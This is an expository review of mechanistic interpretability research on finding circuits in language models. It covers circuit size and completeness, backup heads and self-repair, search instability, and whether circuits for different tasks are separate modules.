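The researchers call the larger circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because replacing the remaining heads there no longer lowers the preference. This is a weak sense of completeness. The circuit's preference is 2.3 times the model's, so it has left out a lot that pushes the other way. It is also further from the model than the smaller circuit, whose preference is 0.59 times the model's. The 189-head circuit would score higher if overshooting were rewarded, and the 79-head circuit if it were penalised. The experiment doesn't identify a natural size at which to stop.

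### Evidence for small circuits

A search that ignores weak components will always return a short list, but removing the listed components can show whether the list is nearly complete. In the example with 52 heads, removing the two strong heads would leave 0.5 nats of the effect. If removing a small circuit leaves almost none of the effect, there can't be a long tail of weak components that works without it.

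Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran this test on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to prefer the verb form that agrees with the subject, such as "are" after "The parents", even when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. The researchers gave every MLP neuron an attribution score on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring neurons. They then replaced the other neurons' activations with averages and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000, gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating only those neurons also did nearly as much damage as ablating all the MLP neurons.

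The size of a circuit depends on the units researchers choose as well as on the network. Circuits became about 100 times smaller when the units were neuron activations taken before the final matrix of the MLP block, rather than the block's outputs. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs, where that matrix has already mixed the neurons together, and this made neurons look like a poor basis for circuits. A better attribution method reduced the size further. A large circuit can therefore result from a poor choice of units.

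This is good evidence that agreement in these sentences depends on few neurons. However, the task is a simple grammatical contrast in four sentence templates. The attention heads also kept working throughout, so the 200 neurons are only the MLP part of the mechanism.

### Signed and absolute contributions

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) makes a much broader claim. Oskin trained a model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small and split it into 46,080 components, each a feed-forward neuron or a single channel of an attention head. The logit of the predicted token is the sum of the components' contributions, plus a term that comes directly from the input. One can rank the contributions and count how many it takes to reach 90% of the total.

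The result depends on how the total is defined. Some components raise the logit and others lower it, and these effects mostly cancel. Over 115 predictions, the median count was 23,971 when the total was the sum of absolute values, 11,974 when it was the sum of positive contributions, and 53 when it was the net sum.

A hypothetical example shows how the counts can differ so much. Ten components contribute +0.3 each, 400 contribute +0.05 each, and 1,000 contribute −0.02 each. The positive contributions sum to +23 and the negative ones to −20, so the net contribution is +3.

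- 90% of the net is 2.7, which the nine largest components reach.
- 90% of the positive total is 20.7, which takes 364 components.
- 90% of the absolute total of 43 is 38.7, which takes 1,195 components.

Oskin argues that the net is the right total because the opposing contributions aren't part of the answer. They are spread thinly over a huge number of components, and three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of its input, regardless of what the model is about to predict. On this view, most of what cancels out comes from the network moving and organising its own data.

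The counting rule is still open to dispute. The nine components contribute 2.7, while the others contribute 20.3 in one direction and 20 in the other, and these totals don't determine which positive contributions the negative ones cancel. Similarly, a business with 23 million in sales and 20 million in costs makes a profit of 3 million. If its nine largest customers together spend 2.7 million, they are responsible for 90% of the profit only if all the costs are assigned to the other customers. The count also depends on components outside the circuit. If the 1,000 opposing components disappeared, the net would rise to 23 and the count from 9 to 364, even though the nine large components had not changed.

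Oskin's interventions are better evidence because they don't depend on the rule. Removing the 13 highest-ranked components was enough to change the typical prediction, while removing random sets of up to 128 changed at most 5% of predictions. In a separate search, Oskin looked for the smallest set of components at the final position that could produce the predicted token when all others at that position were set to zero. The median size was eight. Random sets of eight never worked, and the eight components with the largest contributions worked only 7% of the time.

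The test that gave the figure of eight components is easier to pass than it may seem. All earlier positions run normally, so the eight components can use everything the model has already computed there. They only have to put the same token first, not reproduce the model's confidence, and zeroing the other components also removes whatever supported rival tokens. In 12% of cases, the same token came first with no components kept, and Oskin excluded those. A second version replaced the removed components with the output of the fixed linear function. It needed about 18 components, against 16 with zeros under the same search, so the result doesn't depend entirely on zeroing. The test also used only predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, and Oskin found that confident predictions depend on fewer components.

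Oskin's and Gao and Gao's results don't contradict each other. A few components may be enough to put a token first, while the size of its lead depends on dozens of heads. Oskin also fitted a new circuit to each prediction, and a set that works for one token needn't work for the next. (How often the same components recur is a matter for a later section.)

### Would a search find a small circuit anyway?

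Random sets are a weak control for a search. There are about 5 × 10³² ways to choose eight components from 46,080, so a search might find a combination that works even if a random choice fails and the network has no real mechanism for the task. A better control is to run the same search where no such mechanism exists.

Researchers have left the weights of image models at random values and learned only a mask, which selects the parts of each network to keep. The masked networks performed well on vision tasks. The weights were never trained, so the performance came from the choice of mask. Learning a mask is a form of training, and with enough components to choose from, it can build a mechanism instead of finding one that already exists.

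A 2026 experiment showed that the same thing can happen in language models, even ones designed to be easy to interpret. Weight-sparse transformers are trained with only a small fraction of their weights nonzero, and learned masks reduce them to small circuits that people can read. An independent replication confirmed that these circuits looked interpretable and were usually smaller than those in ordinary models. It then tested whether the circuits matched what the full model does.

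One task was to continue sentences such as "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she", and about ten nodes were enough. The researcher then made the correct continuation "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed fewer nodes, so size carries some information. But if 30 nodes can perform a task the model had no reason to learn, a circuit of that size is poor evidence of a mechanism.

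In another task, each sentence had two names, and the right pronoun matched the first name's gender. The search used only sentences where one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by following the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. On sentences where both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. The researcher ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found circuits that did well on the original sentences. Many of these circuits used the second rule and gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders matched.

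Individual nodes also changed roles. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. In the pronoun circuit, the head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every word. It still worked because the remaining nodes were active almost only on names.

The replication also found technical reasons why the circuits were so small. Setting removed nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, which could require around 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. The final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the transformer computes the logits, also contributed. Removing most of the components shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. A few nodes that each push weakly towards the right answer can then together look as strong as the many that did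 so in the full model. Fixing the rescaling at its original strength made the circuits much larger, which made them generalise better in one model but worse in another.

Some searches are more vulnerable than others. The mask in these experiments was trained to perform the task, so it was free to exploit accidental combinations. An attribution score instead estimates each component's effect in the intact model, and researchers such as Arora and colleagues keep the highest-scoring components, which makes the search less likely to produce a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Oskin's search for sufficient sets is somewhere in between, since it repeatedly adds and removes components while checking whether the known answer survives. It sometimes failed, usually after building a set of several hundred components, so it can't make every prediction work. But when Oskin compared two tokens that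 each win in similar contexts, the net count gave a circuit of tens of components even for the losing token, so a small count alone doesn't show that a circuit decided the prediction.

One possible remedy is to test a circuit by ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the components outside it, rather than all of them at once. A search can choose which components to remove so that the resulting errors cancel, but only if the exact set to be ablated is known in advance. A circuit that depends on this cancellation should fail when different subsets are ablated.

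### When many circuits fit

A network may also contain several working circuits that a search could return, like the interchangeable copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found. In a small enough network, researchers can count them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly.

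Each of the 85 circuits also had many possible interpretations, which assign a logic gate such as AND or OR to every neuron. On average, about 536 interpretations fitted a circuit's activations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the count left out the largest circuits.

It's unclear how far this carries over to language models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several gates at once, up to about four, and a language model uses its components for far more tasks. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem can persist in larger networks. Oskin's results also support this. The search for a sufficient set succeeded almost as often when it started from random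 components as when it started from the highest-ranked ones, and it found sets of the same median size. In a fifth of cases, the sets found from the two starting points had no components in common.

If circuits of many sizes all reproduce a behaviour, a search for the smallest will return a small one, whether or not the network relies on it more than on the others. The reported size is then the minimum among the possible explanations. It is a poor estimate of how much of the network takes part, because all of these circuits run together in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest circuit solves the problem, since one extra node is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

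### Different data, different circuits

Even with a fixed rule, the circuit depends on which prompts the researchers use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks, including IOI. They drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling its prompts with replacement (bootstrapping) and ran the search on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in either. This measure, the Jaccard index, ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits.

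The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts, or generating new ones from the same source, changed the circuits less, with averages of about 0.8. The instability starts in the scores of individual edges. When the researchers measured each edge's effect exactly, without gradient estimates, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With a fast gradient estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

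The search settings also affected which circuit was found. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven reasonable combinations of settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges. One nine-edge circuit shared only one edge with the most typical circuit, which had six edges. However, these circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least about 70% of prompts. They were too small to do the task, so the differences between them don't show that circuits large enough to work would vary as much.

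The researchers suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under bootstrapping as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also note that their measure treats all edges alike, so it could hide a stable core surrounded by edges that vary between resamples. In the example with 52 heads, suppose two searches each add heads until they reach 85% of the effect. Both find the two strong heads, and each fills the remaining 31 places from the fifty weak ones, more or less at random. Their expected overlap is only about 0.47, although the mechanism is the same. Reporting how often each head appeared over many resamples would be more informative than reporting a single circuit. The two strong heads would appear every time and each weak head about 62% of the time, which would reveal the weak heads that any single circuit leaves out.

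## Which parts of a mechanism do the searches miss?

Resampling can reveal a weak head that one search includes and the next leaves out. It doesn't help with components that nearly every search leaves out. Searches consistently miss some important components because removing them one at a time changes almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues describe the simplest case. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that run in parallel and feed into an OR, so either one alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly. A search for a small, faithful circuit will return one and drop the other, because including both would increase the circuit's size without improving its performance. The result is faithful but incomplete, because the model uses both. Deleting C₁ would not switch the behaviour off, since C₂ would still produce it.

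### Two tests of completeness

In Wang and colleagues' knockout test of completeness, let M be the model, C the circuit, K the parts of C removed from both, and F the average score on the task. The incompleteness score for K is

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

where C \ K is the circuit without K. A circuit is complete if this score is small for every K. In the OR example, suppose the model scores 3, and so does either circuit alone. Take C₁ as the circuit under test. If K is empty, the incompleteness score is |3 − 3| = 0, which is just the faithfulness test. If K is the whole of C₁, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. The incompleteness score is then 3.

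Testing every K is difficult because a circuit with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets, yet a gap may appear only when one particular combination is missing. The 26 heads of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Removing ten random subsets and removing each class of heads in turn both gave small incompleteness scores. The third method built K one head at a time, choosing heads to maximize the score. It found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One such subset had two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the subsets mixed classes in this way, they didn't reveal what the circuit was missing.

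The researchers ran the same tests on a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it was more faithful. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was much less complete. The greedy search, however, found similarly large failures in both circuits.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, consider sampled subsets unreliable, so they remove the whole circuit and measure how accurately the rest of the model does the task. If accuracy stays well above chance, the circuit is missing part of the mechanism. This test is close to setting K equal to C in the subset test, and it detects the missing part in the OR example because the model still works without C₁.

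In GPT-2 small, the removal test distinguished between search methods on one task but not on another. The first task was to choose between a right and a wrong form, such as "themselves" and "herself" after "Many girls insulted". Accuracy was 54.6% after the researchers removed a circuit found by ACDC, and 21.0% after they removed one found by their own method, which also trains the rest of the model to fail. Guessing would give about 50%, so at 21.0% the rest of the model usually preferred the wrong form. On IOI, the rest of the model scored between 49% and 58% whichever method had found the circuit. It scored 50.6% without ACDC's circuit, but that circuit scored only 51.6% on its own, so it passed the removal test without being able to do the task.

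A proposed circuit can also pass the removal test simply because removing it breaks something the model needs for many tasks. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan et al.) reports that corrupting the first MLP block of GPT-2 small wiped out its performance on every task tested. A "circuit" made up of that block alone would therefore pass the removal test for any of those tasks.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

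In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the way components combine to work out which parts a search will miss. Their toy model has two heads, A₁ and A₂, that feed a component B. Each head outputs 0 when ablated and 1 otherwise, except that A₂'s normal output is 1.5 in the ADDER version. B adds the heads' outputs to get x, then computes max(0, x − 1) for AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR, and x for ADDER. The table gives B's output in each experiment.

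| Gate | Normal run | Noise A₁ | Noise A₂ | Corrupted run | Denoise A₁ | Denoise A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The AND and OR rows match Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, where noising misses the inputs to the OR gate and denoising misses the inputs to the AND gate. Either method reveals the inputs to the ADDER gate. Most circuit searches use noising, so the inputs to OR gates are the main thing they miss.

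Noising searches differ in how much of an OR gate they find. When ACDC tests A₁ first, it deletes A₁ because the output doesn't change, then keeps A₂ because it is the only input left. If it had tested A₂ first, it would have kept A₁. A learned mask also keeps only one input, because the size penalty outweighs the benefit of keeping the second. Which input it keeps depends on the mask's starting values. Attribution scores miss both inputs, because the OR function is flat at x = 2.

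Chen and colleagues also derive the smallest circuits that do as well as possible on each test:

- For faithfulness, the circuit needs every input to the AND and ADDER gates, but only one input to each OR gate.
- For the removal test, it needs every input to the OR and ADDER gates, but only one input to each AND gate, since losing one is enough to break the gate.

Searching for the smallest circuit that passes either test therefore misses part of the mechanism. A better search algorithm wouldn't fix this, because the omitted parts don't affect the score.

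### Searching in both directions

To remedy this, the researchers run each search in both directions and combine the results. In ACDC, an edge survives if the sum of its noising and denoising effects exceeds the threshold. For attribution scores, they add the scores computed on the normal and corrupted prompts. For learned masks, they train one mask in each direction and average the two. They can also classify the edges by gate type. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. The noising and denoising circuits must be about the same size, or some ADDER edges will be misclassified.

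Chen and colleagues tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the gap was largest for attribution scores. Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC and learned masks but improved for attribution scores. The analysis predicts this improvement, because a circuit with neither input to an OR gate can't be faithful.

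Combined circuits also varied less between runs. At 5,000 edges on IOI, two masks learned by noising differed on about 510 more edges than two combined masks did. For ACDC, the difference was 127 edges. Some of the variety among equally good circuits may therefore come from searches picking different inputs to the same OR gate. But averaging two masks would probably reduce the variation anyway, so the 510-edge difference is weaker evidence for this.

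The gates found in the IOI circuit fit the roles of its heads. Edges into an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. Edges into an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles. For example, an induction head needed both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. How common each gate is in the network remains unclear, because ACDC found about equal numbers of edges for the three gates, while the other two methods found far fewer OR edges.

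### Between the gates

Real components rarely behave like perfect gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, replace the three categories with a continuous quantity:

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

In the toy model, the interaction is 1 − 0 = 1 for an input to the AND gate, 0 − 1 = −1 for an input to the OR gate, and 0 for an input to the ADDER gate. A positive value means a component matters more when the rest of the model has its normal inputs, and a negative value means it matters less.

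In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers have negative interactions, so noising underestimates their importance. The duplicate token and previous token heads have almost no effect under denoising because they need other heads to work at the same time. This agrees with the AND gate that Chen and colleagues found.

Whether this matters depends on the prompts. The researchers ranked GPT-2 small's heads by their noising effects and by their denoising effects. On subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15. The researchers also proved that the interaction is at most the product of three things: how far the corruption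 moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the rest of the network is. So noising and denoising should disagree most when the original and corrupted prompts differ a lot.

Some benchmarks test search methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from human-written code, because the correct circuit is then known. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interactions were essentially zero, so a method can do well on many of these models even if it can't handle OR gates.

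Effects don't add up across sets of heads either. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the IOI logit difference fell by 3.68. When they corrupted only the 26 heads in the circuit, it fell by about 4.7. A larger drop in a removal test therefore doesn't always mean that the circuit includes more of the mechanism.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Both inputs to an OR gate are active in a normal run, but a backup head may do very little until another head fails, which makes it harder to find. Wang and colleagues found theirs by accident, when they removed all three name movers to check for further copies and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that directly affected the output and kept the eight outside the circuit with effects above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the original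 name movers, and one seems to copy the subject's name, which is the wrong answer.

Self-repair also occurs outside IOI. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in language models and found that a later layer seemed to compensate. One can measure self-repair by comparing how much a head adds to a token's logit with how much the logit falls when the head is ablated. If the head adds 1.0 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.4, later components have made up the other 0.6.

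Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for every attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the kind of text it was trained on. For each head, they used the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though it was usually incomplete. Ablation therefore underrates many heads on ordinary text too, and so does a search that scores heads by ablation.

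Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing, so no score based on those three measurements can tell the two apart. The researchers therefore measure each head's effect twice, before and after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows.

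A test on the IOI circuit removed the three name movers as the main heads. A randomly chosen backup then ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Adding the heads found by this method to a circuit without backups roughly halved its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24.

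The 94% figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Wang and colleagues had identified the eight backups in much the same way, by looking for heads that mattered once the name movers were removed. The method's larger limitation is that it needs someone to supply the main heads. If the original search found the wrong ones, the method will look for backups to the wrong heads.

Some self-repair has no backup to find, because the rescaling in the normalisation steps can restore part of the lost effect.

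An explanation of how the model produced one answer can reasonably leave out a dormant backup, since the model gets the answer without it. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour, or predict what the model will do when damaged, needs to know about the backups. The IOI backups weren't fully dormant either. Wang and colleagues report that the heads that took over had already contributed slightly before the name movers were removed.

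### Heads that push against the right answer

A search can miss heads that suppress the right answer, such as the IOI circuit's two negative name movers, even though ablating them has a large effect. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the model's confidence in case its answer is wrong. The heads also take part in self-repair. When the name movers were ablated, both negative heads suppressed the right answer less, and one began to promote it.

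A search that maximises task performance will drop heads that reduce it, whereas one that minimises the difference from the full model's predictions, as ACDC does, may keep them because removing them can increase that difference.

Researchers who rank heads face a similar choice. They can order heads by the size of their effects, which puts strong suppressors near the top, or by signed effects, which puts them at the bottom. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two on 15 combinations of model and task. When they patched heads one at a time, signed ranking scored 0.59 for faithfulness and ranking by size scored 0.50. With attribution scores, the figures were 0.53 and 0.43. Their measure doesn't penalise a circuit for outperforming the full model. A researcher who chooses the higher-scoring method will therefore leave out suppressors, including any like the heads in the in-context learning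 circuit that make the most recent label less likely.

### Holding the backups still

Vaidyanathan and colleagues borrow another approach to backups from philosophical work on causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw appears to have made no difference. Its effect becomes visible if one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, because the bottle would then survive without Suzy's throw.

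In a transformer, the equivalent of Billy's rock is a later component that would compensate for an ablated one. The researchers run the normal prompt, replace the outputs of the heads under test with corrupted values, and hold some later components, which they call witnesses, at their values from the normal run. A backup held this way can't respond to the loss of the main head.

In the IOI circuit, ordinary noising understates the effect of the main name movers so much that their backups look more important. Under noising, the main heads have an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. With witnesses, the main heads have an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

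Nobody knows in advance which components will compensate, so the method averages over many random choices of witnesses. Testing every set of heads with every set of witnesses is impossible in a large model, so the search algorithm, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth testing. It gives each head a score that determines how likely it is to be drawn, then draws sets of heads, corrupts each set and measures the damage. It then raises the scores of heads in the sets whose corruption did the most damage. The sets shrink as the search proceeds, from 20 heads to one in GPT-2 small. A large set may include both a main head and its backup, which exposes their joint effect even without witnesses.

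JuntaLearner was tested on five tasks in each of three models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each circuit was measured by the damage from removing it, its faithfulness, and its specificity, which is the damage to the chosen task minus the average damage to the others. The table gives averages over circuit sizes, using the circuit recognition score, and higher numbers are better. Patching and both kinds of attribution score use signed rankings. MAttr is a learned method that trains by corrupting everything outside the circuit.

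| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching heads one at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attribution scores | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Attribution scores with averaged gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner clearly beats attribution scores but is only about 0.01 ahead of patching heads one at a time. The tuned version does better, partly because the researchers chose its best settings separately for each task and measure. Speed on large models is the stronger practical reason to use JuntaLearner. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, training took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head, but it was slower on the two smaller models.

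The gains came from testing heads in sets, not from witnesses, which none of the three settings in the second row uses. Holding every eligible witness fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3, it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores.

The tests may be part of the reason. When the researchers remove a circuit to score it, they let all the other components respond as usual. A ranking that correctly puts the main heads first can then score badly, because removing only those heads brings in the backups. Witnesses help to show what each head does in the intact model, but someone trying to disable a behaviour also has to deal with the backups.

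### Combinations that stay hidden

A search that uses both noising and denoising can still miss components. Suppose the model gets the right answer if A and B both work, or if C and D both work. Noising A changes nothing, because C and D still work. Denoising A also changes nothing, because B is still corrupted. The same is true of B, C and D, so testing components one at a time misses all four in both directions. Chen and colleagues avoid this case in their analysis by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output.

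Testing heads in sets can expose such a mechanism if a set includes at least one part of each route. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and only four would break the behaviour in this example. A random set of 20 heads would break it about 6% of the time, so it helps to start with large sets. But a mechanism with more routes is harder to expose this way, and no feasible number of random draws can rule out a combination nobody has tried. In the IOI circuit, random subsets suggested almost nothing was missing, but a greedy search then found large gaps.

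JuntaLearner's default search also doesn't favor suppressing heads. It looks for sets whose removal hurts task performance, and removing a suppressor usually improves performance. Its main experiments cover only attention heads, so they can't show whether an MLP block compensates for a missing head.

Researchers can't easily tell how much these methods miss on a new task. For IOI, they can check a search against a list of backups from a detailed manual study. Gong and colleagues extended their method to eight models outside the GPT-2 family, which had no such list, and compared the heads it added with random sets of the same size. The added heads did better on all eight models. This shows that the method finds some of the missing parts, but not how many are left.

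## Are the circuits for different tasks separate modules?

Completeness tests check whether a circuit contains everything the model uses for one task, but not whether other tasks use the same parts. A phrase like "the IOI circuit" makes a circuit sound like a module, a part of the network with one job that researchers can study on its own or remove without affecting anything else.

Whether different tasks use separate modules affects model coverage. If every task has its own module, each new circuit explains a new part of the network, and researchers have a huge number left to find. If tasks share most of their parts, the hundredth circuit may add little that is new.

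To find out whether a circuit is specific to its task, researchers have to find circuits for several tasks in the same model and test each circuit on the other tasks. Studying one task at a time can't show this, because a component that the model needs for everything, such as the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, looks like part of every task's circuit.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani (2026) made this comparison in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3-4B. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a short passage, and the easy and hard questions from ARC, a set of school science exams.

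They scored components with two attribution methods, Hanna and colleagues' gradient averaging (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). RelP needs only one backward pass, but it changes the rules for passing credit back through the layers.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani kept the top-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts. They then removed circuits by setting their units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts:

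specificity gap = loss from removing the task's own circuit − average loss from removing another task's circuit

They did all this twice, once with heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with single MLP neurons.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
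| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The same heads and blocks mattered on most prompts for a task, but removing a task's own circuit did hardly more damage than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but they covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical prompt. This is still far above chance, because if each prompt's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of the circuits. Replacing units with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

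Differences in circuit size can't explain all of the neurons' specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for the hard ARC questions has about 170 neurons, while the other five circuits average about 2,600. Removing the small circuit still damaged that task more than removing one of the others typically did. Size may have contributed to the specificity in the colour task, whose own circuit has about 6,900 neurons while the others average 1,200.

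IOI is an exception, because removing its neuron circuit didn't lower accuracy. A further experiment by Li and Subramani on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. It used features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Removing the 256 features that mattered on at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani concluded that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A list of the units that recur across prompts can therefore leave out the ones that do the task.

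Features and neurons gave similar results on the other measures. Average reuse in that model was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and the two kinds of circuits were about equally specific. So switching to learned features didn't produce circuits that were both stable and specific, at least in the one model where Li and Subramani tried it.

### Why large units look shared

An MLP block in these models contains roughly 8,000 to 10,000 neurons. Suppose addition depends on 100 neurons in a block and IOI on 100 others. A search over blocks would put that block in both circuits, and removing it would damage both tasks, but a search over neurons would find no overlap. Similarly, two tasks may use different features of the same attention head, since networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

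An analysis detailed enough to separate the circuits for two tasks can also separate the circuits for two prompts within one task. For example, the sum 47 + 63 may need some neurons that 21 + 18 doesn't. The meaning of "the circuit for addition" therefore depends on the choice of unit, though neither choice is wrong.

Some of the overlap between the larger circuits also comes from how many units the search must return. Gemma 2 2B has 234 units (attention heads and MLP blocks), so a 10% circuit contains 24. EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks in this model, which has only 26 of them. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 MLP blocks must share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or 0.85, regardless of the task. For Boolean logic and IOI, the circuits were identical.

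This affects the removal tests too. In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt's EAP-IG circuit contains 17 to 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks on average, depending on the task. A model probably can't do much without most of its MLP blocks, so removing one circuit can't do much more damage than removing another. When circuits contained only 1% of the components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

To control for general damage, Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of components from the rest of the model, matched for size and for the mix of heads and blocks. Under EAP-IG, models lost 56% more of their original accuracy when the task's circuit was removed than when the random set was, averaged over models and tasks. But for addition in Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for a matched control, so the 56% figure is hard to interpret. The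 neuron circuits don't have this problem, because they contain a small fraction of the neurons. Models lost 49% more of their original accuracy when these circuits were removed than when matched sets were.

Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive parts, this time using only components that appeared on every prompt. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Large units can therefore be specific to a task, but addition was the only clear case.

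In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, whose functions the researchers didn't analyse, and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when the text contains nothing relevant to their function. Another attended to digits in addition problems, true and false values in Boolean logic, and names in IOI. This second head seems to do a similar job in several tasks, which is a more interesting kind of reuse than a general dependence on MLP blocks.

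### Two methods, one task

Surprisingly, the choice of attribution method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had one of 0.56. If the circuits being compared were equal in size, the first pair would share about 37% of their components and the second about 72%.

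This was true only of heads and blocks. For neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a low overlap index of 0.16, but circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, apart from those for the two ARC tasks.

An overlap figure needs a baseline. Much of an overlap index of 0.56 between two tasks can come from a method that selects the same MLP blocks every time, rather than from a shared mechanism. A low figure also needs a baseline, because two searches on the same task can return different circuits.

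### Rare words and common words

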